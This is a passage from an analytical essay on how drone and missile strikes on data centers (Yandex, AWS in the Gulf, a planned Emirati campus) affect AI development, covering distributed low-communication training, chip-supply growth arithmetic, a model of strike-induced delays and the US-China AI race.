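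At a company conference in early December, Alexander Zinchenko, technical director of the Yandex division that runs Disk, said that the service had lost no data. The business site RB.RU (2026) reported him as saying that 99.9 percent of files were accessible. A Vedomosti article of December 2 gave 99.99 percent. The lower figure would mean ten times as many inaccessible files, though the difference is trivial for most users.

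On November 10, Yandex announced that it had restored 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and could not recover the other 2.84 percent. It attributed the loss to severe equipment damage and the lack of backups on its platform. Customers who had used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes, based on the amount of data the company had reported for 2025.

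It is unclear what the percentage measures. Meduza describes it as a share of all customer data in Yandex's cloud, while The Moscow Times' *Nearly 3% of Cloud Customer Data Permanently Lost After Drone Strikes* (2026) describes it as a share of the data that the attacks affected. If Meduza is right, the total includes data that was never at a damaged site, so the percentage understates the share lost at the damaged sites. If half the data had been at those sites, for example, they would have lost 5.7 percent of what they held.

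Yandex made backups the default for cloud customers and continued to spread its cloud computing across new, independent locations in other Russian regions, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). The new locations reduced the risk that further attacks would cause as much disruption. Their opening does not show that total capacity had returned to its previous level, because Yandex had not said how much equipment it had lost and the new locations also needed servers.

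The table compares the two companies.

| | Amazon in the Gulf | Yandex |
|---|---|---|
| Services | Most customers running in other regions by September, six months after the attack | Key functions restored in 18 days |
| Data | Permanent loss in one Emirati zone and all of Bahrain, by Meduza's account | 2.84% of cloud customers' data lost; almost all Disk files accessible by December |
| Computing capacity | AWS promised to replace damaged equipment | Up to six months for new equipment; new regional locations opening |

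The dates in the first row do not show that Yandex restored services faster than Amazon, because September is only when Amazon described the result. Many AWS customers may have moved within days. Amazon also had working regions worldwide, whereas Yandex had at least partly lost half of its main sites.

For an AI developer, the data row is probably the least worrying. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or one fifty-thousandth of what Yandex's customers lost, and keeping copies in several places is cheap. The 2.84 percent consisted of files whose owners had no backup on the platform, and a developer that had spent large sums on training a model would have little excuse for not backing it up. Training data and records of experiments take more space, so a company that was careless about backups could still lose something useful.

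### The supercomputers that survived

All three of Yandex's AI supercomputers, Chervonenkis, Galushkin and Lyapunov, were at the sites that Ukraine hit, two of them at Sasovo. They run on A100s, an older Nvidia chip that Russia cannot easily buy because of export controls. On October 16 Martin expected their loss to set back Russian AI further. On October 26 Yandex announced that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, as Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026) reported.

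Yandex had good reason to reassure customers and investors, and three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year, so its statement does not prove that every chip survived. The statement is still plausible, because a drone can make a building unusable without destroying everything inside.

The machines survived but had not yet returned to operation on October 26, according to The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026). The two at Sasovo had therefore been idle for at least 18 days.

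Martin argues that data centers are vulnerable partly because, unlike bombers, they cannot move when threatened. The buildings and their power supply cannot move, but surviving chips can be trucked to another suitable site. A source close to Yandex told Forbes Russia that its three supercomputers worked independently, so the company could place them at different sites. A single large cluster would be harder to move because it would need a new building with enough power, cooling and fast connections for all its chips.

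### How far these cases apply to AI

The sites attacked in 2026 were mainly ordinary cloud data centers, and none belonged to a leading AI developer's main training program. Amazon and Yandex lost servers for banking, shopping, email and other work that they could often move elsewhere in small pieces. A large training run needs closely linked chips, and rented servers scattered among several competitors would be a poor replacement. The 18 days Yandex took to restore its main services therefore do not show how soon a developer could resume training a large model.

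Yandex's AI supercomputers were also very small by current standards. The Insider gives their combined speed as 50.36 petaflops, or about 50 quadrillion calculations a second. That is roughly the speed of 4,000 A100 chips, assuming each sustained about 13 trillion calculations a second on the test used to rank supercomputers. An A100 is about a third as powerful as an H100 for AI work, so Yandex had the equivalent of little more than 1,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about a thousand times as much computing power. Destroying all of Yandex's machines would not have noticeably changed the world's supply of AI compute.

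Martin therefore expects the attacks to have minimal effect on the international competition in AI. Russia already trailed the United States and China, by as much as three to five years according to a Russian university close to the government. The country also had trouble obtaining advanced chips and had lost many engineers since invading Ukraine in 2022.

The military effect is just as hard to judge from these cases. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy suggested that the attacks on Yandex had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, but others soon disputed this. The well-documented losses were civilian, and we cannot infer from them how an army would fare without its computing, because these data centers may have done little work for Russian units at the front.

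Russia's difficulty in buying new servers may also not be typical of other countries. A large American company has better access to chips and more places to install them, so it might replace a few thousand chips much sooner than Yandex could. Replacing a million would be much harder while chips are so scarce.

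## Dispersing and hardening AI compute

Yandex opened new sites after Ukrainian drones had hit the old ones. An AI developer could spread its chips out before an attack, but how hard that would be depends on what the chips do. Inference is easy to divide among distant sites. Training is much harder to divide because all the chips work on one model and have to keep exchanging results.

### Why training has been concentrated

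Most large training runs use many copies of the same model, each on its own group of chips. Each group works through a different batch of examples and calculates how to adjust every weight. The groups then average their adjustments and apply the average, so the copies are identical when the next step begins. Every group has to wait for the slowest one, so a slow link or a single failed chip can hold up the whole run.

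These exchanges involve a lot of data. The time they add to each training step is roughly:

**t = 2 × W × b / (R × H)**

W is the number of weights, b is the number of bits sent for each weight, R is the link speed in bits per second, and H is the number of steps between exchanges. The factor of 2 accounts for sending and receiving. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) does this calculation for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, at 32 bits per weight and a typical home upload speed. The table adds cases with a much faster link and less frequent exchanges.

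| Link speed | Exchange after every step | Every 30 steps | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million bits a second (home internet) | 8 days | 6.6 hours | 24 minutes |
| 1 trillion bits a second (dedicated fiber) | 43 seconds | 1.4 seconds | 0.09 seconds |

DeepSeek V3 took about 235,000 steps to train, so the run would have lasted about 5,000 years over home internet connections. A large cluster usually finishes the calculations for one step in seconds or tens of seconds, so even the faster link would slow training considerably if the sites exchanged data after every step.

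Distance causes a separate delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a thousandth of a second, so a signal takes 10,000 times as long to cover 1,000 kilometers as to cross a 100-meter hall. This matters most when a model is too large for one chip, because the chips that share a copy have to exchange intermediate results many times within each step. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) calls the speed of light a key bottleneck. The company puts up to 72 chips in a rack and stacks the racks on two floors to shorten the cables between them.

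### Training across linked campuses

Companies have begun to train AI models across several campuses, mainly because a single site can't always supply enough power and space. In 2025 Microsoft connected a new campus in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin over a dedicated fiber network. Each campus can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips into one cluster, and the wider network also includes older supercomputers. A Microsoft manager quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft unveils its first "AI superfactory"* described the system as "a network of sites supporting that one job". Google DeepMind has also trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI.

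Companies now sell the equipment for training across several data centers. NVIDIA's *What Teams Use to Train Across Multiple Data Centers as One Fabric* (2026) advertises a network product that joins distant data centers into one training system, and Google Cloud offers a network that can extend across several data centers. Training could spread much further, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run on a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart.

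Linking campuses prevents one attack from destroying all the chips, but it gives less protection than German aircraft firms got from dividing 27 plants among hundreds of workshops. Each linked campus is still among the largest computing sites in the world. If the campuses exchange data after every training step, losing one also halts the others until engineers can restart the run without it.

### Training with fewer exchanges

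Low-communication training lets sites work separately for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. They adapted it from federated learning, a way of training one model on many people's devices without collecting their data in one place. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
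2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, usually between 30 and 500.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared starting point and sends out the difference.
4. The sites average these differences, use the average to update the shared model, and start again from step 1.

The update in the last step is:

**new weights = old weights − α × average of (old weights − site's weights)**

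If α is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' models. DiLoCo gets much better results by using momentum, which adds part of the previous rounds' updates to the current one.

Exchanging data every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold. But the sites' models drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them gives a slightly worse model than synchronizing at every step would. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss of quality as the method's central limitation.

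Sites can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over ordinary internet connections, with an exchange every 30 steps. Each site sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, which cut the data by a factor of 64. It sent each change in 14 bits instead of the usual 32, with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. This cut the data by a further factor of about 2.3, or 146 in total. With the 30 steps between exchanges, total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than in ordinary training. Each site kept a running record of the changes it had not sent and added them to later rounds, so they were not simply lost.

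Covenant-72B was the largest model trained collaboratively over the internet when it appeared in March 2026. It did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data center on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1 percent to Llama's 65.6 on a broad test of knowledge, but 80.6 to Llama's 84.3 on a test of everyday reasoning. The company 0G reports a larger demonstration of its own training method, DiLoCoX, with 107 billion weights and 357 times less communication.

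Neither is close to the leading models. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a little dated by 2026. About 20 participants trained it, each with eight Nvidia chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight for every word fragment of text. Covenant-72B therefore took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, roughly a thousandth of what the largest models of 2025 required. Epoch AI considers training over the internet at the scale of the leading models technically feasible, but doubts that the groups pursuing it will gather enough chips this decade.

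A government or large company under attack would already own the chips, and would probably have tens of well-connected sites rather than thousands of volunteers. The internet experiments are useful to it mainly as evidence that training can continue over poor links.

### What happens when a site drops out

In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) at Google tested a version of DiLoCo designed to survive failures. They divided the chips into independent groups that send model updates to a central program. The program waits briefly for late updates, then applies those it has received. A group that fails contributes nothing until it returns and copies the current model from another group.

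In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each chip failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. Conventional training spent 58 percent of the available computing time on useful work, even when it could continue on fewer chips, compared with 88 percent when the chips were split into eight independent groups. In actual training runs with models of up to 9 billion weights, the eight-group method matched conventional training on tests of text and images. It also used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

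These were random failures of single chips that soon came back, whereas a missile strike could remove an entire group for months. The design should cope with that too, since the other groups don't wait for the missing one, but training would be slower without the lost chips. The remaining groups would also need a working link to the central program or to a replacement. Covenant-72B similarly depended on a shared service, because its participants exchanged updates through one company's online storage.

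### How many sites are worth having

Researchers disagree about how much efficiency low-communication training loses. Epoch AI cites tests in which training across eight sites instead of one took 1.5 times as much compute to get the same result. If the penalty keeps growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much. The results from Google suggest a smaller penalty, and Douillard and colleagues found that their method compared better with conventional training as models grew. But the average test scores of two similar models can differ by a few tenths of a point by chance, which could hide a modest loss.

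Using Epoch AI's higher figure, we can estimate how much training capacity would survive an attack:

**E = (1 − k/N) / (N − k)^0.195**

N is the number of equal sites and k is the number destroyed. E is the useful capacity that remains, as a fraction of what all the chips would provide at one undamaged site. With this exponent, eight sites need 1.5 times as much compute as one site. If every site is destroyed, E is zero.

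| Number of sites | No attack | One site destroyed | Three sites destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 87% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 76% | 61% | 25% |
| 8 | 67% | 60% | 46% |
| 16 | 58% | 55% | 49% |

Most of the benefit of dispersal comes from splitting compute among the first few sites. If an enemy can destroy only one site, 16 sites are slightly worse than four, but if it can destroy three, 16 sites retain about twice as much capacity as four. The best number of sites therefore depends on how many the enemy can destroy.

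The first column probably overstates the peacetime cost for a large company. With fast fiber between its campuses, it could train conventionally and switch to low-communication methods only if an attack cut the links. It would need to test the software for those methods before a war.

### Why inference is easier to spread

Running a finished model requires far less coordination than training one. One user's request rarely depends on another's, so two sites can answer different requests without exchanging data. Each site needs only a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model. The racks in Microsoft's new campuses each have more than 14 terabytes of shared memory, so a single rack could hold a 2-terabyte model with plenty of room for users' data.

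Most of the dispersed German workshops made only parts, but an inference site is like a workshop that can build the whole aircraft. If half the sites are destroyed, the others can keep working, although users will face delays or limits unless there is spare capacity. But spreading copies of a valuable model creates more opportunities for theft, so a developer might restrict its best model to a few well-guarded sites even when the computing could be done anywhere.

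Some training is now similar enough to inference to be dispersed in the same way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Producing the attempts is inference, and the sites doing it can use a copy of the model a few updates out of date. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 scattered machines to produce attempts for its INTELLECT-2 model. Epoch AI reports that this work took four times as much compute as adjusting the weights, so about 80 percent of the total was relatively easy to disperse. Even so, Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 at a central site.

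### The redesign of the Emirati campus

The United Arab Emirates had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus on 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, one of the largest such projects outside the United States. Officials began to reconsider soon after Iranian missiles and drones started hitting the Gulf states, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Four of the six people familiar with the project who spoke to Reuters said that the single campus would probably become a network of data centers across the country.

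Officials are also considering building some of the sites underground. They may put the most sensitive data, including the military's, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The new design includes interceptors and jammers to counter drones and missiles. It will probably also include blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

Concrete and rock protect the chips, and backup power and cooling keep them running after damage elsewhere. An underground data center still needs outside electricity and a way to release heat at the surface, just as German tunnel factories depended on outside power and water. An attack could therefore interrupt its work, but the chips would probably survive to resume it. Air defense works better for a few large sites than for many small ones, because each additional site needs its own defenses or goes undefended. A country that spreads out its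 data centers may have to rely more on their number and construction than on interceptors.

The plan was not final in September, and Reuters could not establish how much the changes would cost or how long they would delay the project. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. The first phase, a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. The Emirates can most easily disperse the parts they have not yet built.

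### Building before or during a war

Germany put off dispersing its aircraft industry until the heaviest raids had begun, but could still disperse it quickly. Messerschmitt built a forest factory in two months. A data center takes longer to build. Construction of the Emirati cluster began in 2025, and the first fifth of its capacity is due in 2026. Waits of two years or more for large transformers could delay a new site elsewhere.

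A developer that waited for an attack would therefore have to move its surviving chips into existing data centers, as Yandex did with its supercomputers. Suitable space would be scarce if other companies were doing the same. Building dispersed sites in advance would avoid both this shortage and the loss of output during a move. BMW lost several thousand engines' worth of production when it moved. But the owner would have to pay for extra land, power connections, cooling and staff at every site, whether or not an attack came.

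Running dispersed AI compute might require a similar increase in resources to the German program, which needed an estimated 20 percent more workers. By Epoch AI's figures, training at two sites would take 14 percent more compute than training at one, and training at four would take 31 percent more. Inference would need little or no extra compute.

Underground construction could cost much more. Messerschmitt's underground plant cost about 13 times as much per square foot as its forest factory. Chips make up most of the cost of an AI data center, so protecting the building would raise the total by a smaller proportion. If the building's shell were 5 percent of the cost, for example, making it 13 times as expensive would add 60 percent to the total, or $18 billion for the first phase of the Emirati campus. Disused mines, bunkers and caves already house data centers in the United States, China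 and Europe. They would presumably be cheaper than new tunnels, but few are likely to have enough room and power for a very large cluster.

### Commercial pressure and the effect of a first attack

For now, companies have strong reasons to keep building large sites. On a big campus, many chips share one power connection and one cooling system, and the owner avoids the losses of low-communication training. Epoch AI expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts before they turn to decentralized training. In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College list American plans for campuses of 7 and 11 gigawatts and report that developers plan to put 67 percent of new American data centers in rural areas, where energy is cheaper. This moves computing away from existing hubs but does not make individual sites smaller.

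Companies also save money on protection. Microsoft has described leaving out on-site generators and battery backup for AI chips where the public grid is very reliable, which lowers costs and gets the chips running sooner. It aims for power 99.99 percent of the time, or less than an hour of outages a year. This is sensible in peacetime, since an interrupted training run can resume from a saved copy. But the reliability figure is based on ordinary conditions and would be a poor guide to outages if an enemy were attacking the grid.

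The United States and China also have less reason than the Emirates to prepare. Vogt and Kollars point out that most of their data centers are on their own territory, where only a very aggressive enemy would strike. A company that dispersed its chips would pay the full cost, while much of the benefit would go to the government and to customers. It might do so only if the government required or paid for it, or if insurers charged much more to cover a single large site.

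An attack could quickly change these calculations. The Emirati government accepted the case for a single campus until Iranian drones hit data centers on its territory. After the strikes on Yandex, a UN adviser argued in Euronews' *Data centres are the new front line* (2026) that Europe should rethink where it builds its AI infrastructure. Iran has also declared 18 large technology companies legitimate targets, so even owners whose buildings were not damaged have reason to reconsider.

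Companies in the Gulf have responded by changing their sites rather than leaving. In June, Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a technology forum expected major companies to stay. The redesign that emerged three months later fits that expectation, since it keeps the project but spreads out its later phases. Commercial pressure and fear of attack can both lead to a network of sites, but a company short of electricity would build each site as large as the local supply allowed, while a government expecting missiles would want more, smaller sites.

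Rapid growth in AI compute would help a government that changed its policy after an attack. If world capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, about 70 percent of the chips running at the end of any year would have arrived that year. Rules for new sites could therefore affect most of a country's compute within two or three years, allowing for projects already under construction. But if the war also stopped the supply of new chips, most of the country's compute would stay in the large sites built before the attack unless their owners moved it.

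## How long strikes on compute would delay AI development

Repair crews at Leuna could at best restore the plant to its old capacity. A country that lost most of its data centers might receive enough new chips within a year to more than replace what it lost. An attack would have to destroy compute faster than new chips add it, so the delay depends heavily on whether the attack also cuts off the chip supply.

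### Growth as a form of repair

Suppose a country's AI compute grows by a factor of g each year. An attack destroys a share f of it, but new chips keep arriving as planned. After t years, the country's stock, as a multiple of what it had just before the attack, is:

**K = gᵗ − f**

Without the attack, the country's stock of compute after t periods would be gᵗ times its starting size, where g is the growth factor per period. The attack subtracts a fixed amount, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the stock grows. The country can recover in this sense without speeding up production.

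If a country's compute was tripling every year and an attack destroys 90 percent of it, but new compute keeps arriving as planned, the country is back at its old level in about seven months. After one year it has 2.1 times its pre-attack stock instead of three times, which leaves it about four months behind where it would have been. After two years it has 8.1 times instead of nine, and the gap is about five weeks.

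But if the country also loses 90 percent of its new supply, its stock stays at a tenth of what it would have been. At threefold annual growth, the country is about 2.1 years behind, and the gap does not close until the supply recovers.

Growth is now somewhat slower. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The earlier estimate of 3.3-fold growth covered the period since 2022, including a surge in 2023 when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The 2.5-fold figure covers new chips, not the total stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

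The table repeats the calculation for several growth rates, with 90 percent of existing compute destroyed in each case.

| Yearly growth | Time to regain old level | Behind after one year | Behind after two years | Behind if 90% of new supply is also lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 9.5 months | 7.6 months | 2.9 months | 2.8 years |
| 2.5-fold | 8.4 months | 5.8 months | 2.0 months | 2.5 years |
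| 3-fold | 7.0 months | 3.9 months | 1.2 months | 2.1 years |
| 3.3-fold | 6.5 months | 3.2 months | 0.9 months | 1.9 years |

Even an attack on chip plants would not stop deliveries at once. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, because installation lags sales by one or two quarters. The other 4 to 8 million, like the German bearings in transit between maker and user, were equal to between a quarter and two-thirds of the running stock. If a country with the same proportions lost all its chip plants and 90 percent of its running chips, installing the chips it had already bought would bring it back to between 35 and 77 percent of its previous running compute. It would need undamaged data centers to do this, and the estimate of the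 lag is rough.

### A model of strikes on the United States and China

AI development depends on software as well as chips, so a country's lag in AI development can differ from its lag in chips. A computer model published in 2026 estimates how long strikes on American and Chinese compute would delay AI development. It measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of physical computing multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The model calculates how much an attack would delay a country in reaching a target, such as the effective compute needed to train a superintelligence (an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work).

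The estimate of growth in physical compute comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by Romeo Dean, which expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. This now looks slightly low. If the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 grew 2.5-fold a year, the total would be 125 million by the end of 2027. Each country's share is based largely on Epoch AI's data. China's share starts at about 14 percent and falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, assuming the United States partly closes off imports, smuggling and foreign rentals. Software progress follows a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which extra compute speeds up research.

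The strike model has three levels of attack:

- A minimal strike hits either the largest data centers or the chip supply chain.
- A medium strike hits both.
- A maximal strike hits both and then keeps destroying 90 percent of new compute as it comes online.

Destroying 50 to 90 percent of existing compute delays AI development very little by itself, because new chips soon outnumber the lost ones. Attacking the concentrated chip supply chain causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but it works best early, before the defender has installed most of the chips it needs. Combining the two attacks does not raise the peak much, but the delay stays long even if the strike comes later. The maximal strike works best, for the same reason that repeated raids worked at Leuna.

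The stock formula reproduces much of this pattern without assumptions about software. The next table uses 2.5-fold growth and treats each loss of supply as permanent, although the owners of destroyed chip plants would probably rebuild them within a few years.

| What the attack destroys | Behind after one year | Behind after two years | Time to regain old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of existing compute | 6 months | 2 months | 8 months |
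| 90% of new supply | 10 months | 18 months | Never below it |
| Both | 30 months | 30 months | 2.5 years |
| Both, plus 90% of the chips that still arrive | 40 months | 49 months | 4.9 years |

The strike model's overall estimate is a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario, because by then the defender has most of the chips it needs and its AI systems are improving its software quickly. An earlier strike would cause a longer delay, but at that point the attacker would have little evidence that the rival's program was dangerous enough to justify one.

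These numbers are conditional forecasts that nobody can check against a past attack, whereas the Survey could compare its estimates with German factory records. The strike model extrapolates growth in chips and software to a kind of AI that does not yet exist. Its ranking of the attacks is more reliable than its estimates of delay in years, because the ranking follows mainly from how fast the stock of chips is growing.

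### Giving the surviving chips to one developer

The defender could also change who uses its remaining chips. In the strike model, the government gives the leading AI company 90% of surviving compute and of all later additions, and the company uses it only for research and training. This nearly cancels the effect of a medium strike.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. About 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States, so if all of OpenAI's chips were there, it had 14 to 21 percent of the American total. If OpenAI spent 37 percent of its compute on serving customers, as the strike model assumes for the leading company, it would have 9 to 13 percent of American compute left for research and training.

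Suppose an attack destroys 90 percent of all American compute, and the leading company receives nine-tenths of what survives for research. That is 9 percent of the original total, or between about 70 percent and all of the research compute the company had before. If the attack hit only the chip plants and spared the data centers, the same policy would give the company seven to ten times as much research compute as before, so an attack meant to slow a rival could speed up its most advanced project.

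Olson's argument about ball bearings also applies to computing, because many less important uses of AI compute could be given up. The five best-equipped AI developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image generation and scientific models.

The arithmetic treats surviving chips as interchangeable, so it overstates what the defender could do with them. An attack on the largest sites would leave chips of several makes scattered among smaller sites. These chips would be useful for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, but less suitable for one very large training run. Taking chips from paying customers would also cut the revenue that helps pay for new ones, so the government would have to make up the difference.

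A country can use this reserve only once, and may do so before any attack. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects China to concentrate its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese developer can nearly match the Americans. In the United States, the market could have a similar effect. In an example from Epoch AI, two leading companies that start with a combined 20 percent of world compute and expand a third faster than the world total would have about 80 percent within five years. A strike at that point would destroy mostly frontier AI work, and the government would have much less compute to take from other users.

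### Better research as a substitute for chips

More efficient software lets a country do the same work with fewer chips. Suppose an attack holds a country's compute at a share r of its former path, as happens when it loses the same share of existing chips and new supply. If software efficiency grows by a factor of a each year, the delay in reaching a given amount of effective compute is:

**D = ln(1/r) / (ln g + ln a)**

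Each extra year multiplies effective compute by g × a, and the formula gives the number of years needed to make up the loss. The table assumes that the country has a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have and that chips grow 2.5-fold a year.

| Software efficiency doubles every | Delay |
|---|---|
| No improvement | 30 months |
| 24 months | 22 months |
| 8 months | 14 months |
| 3 months | 7.5 months |

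The eight-month row matches the research that Egan cites. In all the rows with software progress, that progress continues at full speed after the attack. This is doubtful, because researchers test new methods by running experiments on the same scarce chips. If the attack slowed their work, the delays would be longer.

How much losing compute would slow AI development depends on how research speed responds to compute. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed rises with the square root of the compute available. Losing the first half of the chips would then reduce research speed by 29 percent, and losing the second half would eliminate the remaining 71 percent. These diminishing returns limit the damage from a moderate attack but make the last surviving chips extremely valuable. They are another reason why the maximal strike is so much more effective than the others.

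Researchers could also learn more from each experiment by choosing experiments better. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models do this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code on a single H100, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours in total. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, at least two on each task, and the models were compared with the best human attempt.

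The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the human expert, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score, a model twice as efficient would need 20. Since December 2025 the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

If that trend continued, research would become ten times as efficient in about ten months, enough in theory to offset the loss of 90 percent of the chips used for experiments. At the earlier rate, it would take almost four years. The strike model's results therefore depend on which trend holds. Jaffe and Sherburn put their estimate into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assuming that the recent trend continues. This moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028 and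 raised the chance that better experiment selection alone would produce self-sustaining acceleration from 51 to 88 percent. The strike model also bases its software progress on the AI Futures Project's work, so a similar change there would probably shorten its delays.

The efficiency gain would still not replace destroyed chips one for one. TasteVal measures how much time a researcher saves on the same hardware, but a team that has lost most of its machines also can't run as many experiments at once. The 40-hour limit excludes the compute needed to run the AI researcher itself, which a country short of chips would also have to supply. A company that lets AI choose its experiments already has the 2.3-fold gain, so only further improvement would help after an attack. Some of that improvement would have to come from training better models, which takes a lot of compute.

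The tasks also favored AI because they gave quick feedback and easily checked results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a broader kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for agreement among the researchers themselves. These findings are compatible with TasteVal's, because TASTE scores models against people's opinions and TasteVal scores them against actual results. Together they suggest that AI can already save compute within a well-defined project but is less dependable at deciding which projects should get scarce chips.

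### If investors stop paying or attackers widen their targets

The formula K = gᵗ − f assumes that companies keep buying chips at the planned rate while an enemy destroys their data centers. The strike model makes the same assumption, though its author acknowledges that an attack would frighten off private investors and insurers. The model's results therefore apply best to a government that is determined to continue and willing to pay.

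Replacing destroyed compute would be very expensive. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, about 3 percent of American economic output, and says rapid growth after that is not guaranteed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then depend on reserves and outside finance, which could disappear quickly in a war.

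Suppose spending froze at its level on the day of the attack, and the supply of new compute grew only because chips became about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, as they have in the past. A country that lost 90 percent of its compute would be 10 months behind its former path after one year, 12 months after two and 17 months after three. The spending freeze alone would account for about 14 of those 17 months, even if no chips had been destroyed. An attack that did little damage but scared investors could therefore delay AI more than a destructive attack that the government was ready to pay to recover from.

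The model also leaves out attacks on electricity. A power failure stops both surviving and new chips, so giving the chips to one developer would not help. But the delay would be little longer than the outage.

The model also leaves out the deaths of researchers. Their deaths would slow software progress, which would largely continue if only chips were attacked. The slowdown might be smaller than it once would have been, because AI now does a growing share of the research. Deliberately killing researchers would also be an attack on civilians. A war that killed researchers and damaged both power supplies and chips could delay AI development for longer than the model's estimates for lost compute alone.

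### Why a few months could matter

Even a short delay could decide who reaches a particular capability first. At current growth, a country would take a year to reach a milestone that requires 2.5 times its present compute. An attack that destroyed 90 percent of its existing chips but left the supply of new ones alone would delay the milestone by four months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in the spring of 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. On those figures, the weakest attack in the table could change which of the two countries arrived first.

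How much a four-month delay would matter depends on what a country gains by building superintelligence first. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, identifies a premise behind MAIM: China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. A government that believed this might value even a few months very highly, because it could use them to catch up or negotiate. Asia Society rejects the idea that AI competition has a finish line. It expects competitors to copy each advance and points out that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. If it is right, the delay would change little. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how human-level AI would affect competition between the two countries, so leaders would have to guess how much a short lead was worth.

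The narrow gap also raises doubts about how closely progress follows compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses the rule of thumb that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. By that rule, the sevenfold American advantage should give a lead of about 10 to 20 months, several times the gap that Asia Society reports. One likely reason is that a trailing country can make up for some of its missing chips by learning from the leader's published methods and model outputs. If so, the same loss of compute would delay a leading country more than a trailing one, because the leader has nobody to copy, at least until it fell behind and could begin copying too.

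An attacker that gained a few months might also struggle to use them. The strike model's author expects the victim to move its remaining work into protected sites under military control and race harder. If the attacker wanted time to make AI safer or to negotiate limits, the strike would have given its rival strong reasons to distrust any agreement. Retaliation against the attacker's data centers could cancel the gain.

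## Whether losing compute weakens a rival's forces

A country that fell a year behind in AI after a strike would still have the same ships, missiles and trained troops. Its forces would fight less well only if they had relied on the lost chips. Armed forces can use compute to run models for their daily work, train better models and help design new weapons. Losing the models they use daily could hurt them within minutes, but losing help with weapons design might make no difference for years.

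### From lost chips to weaker forces

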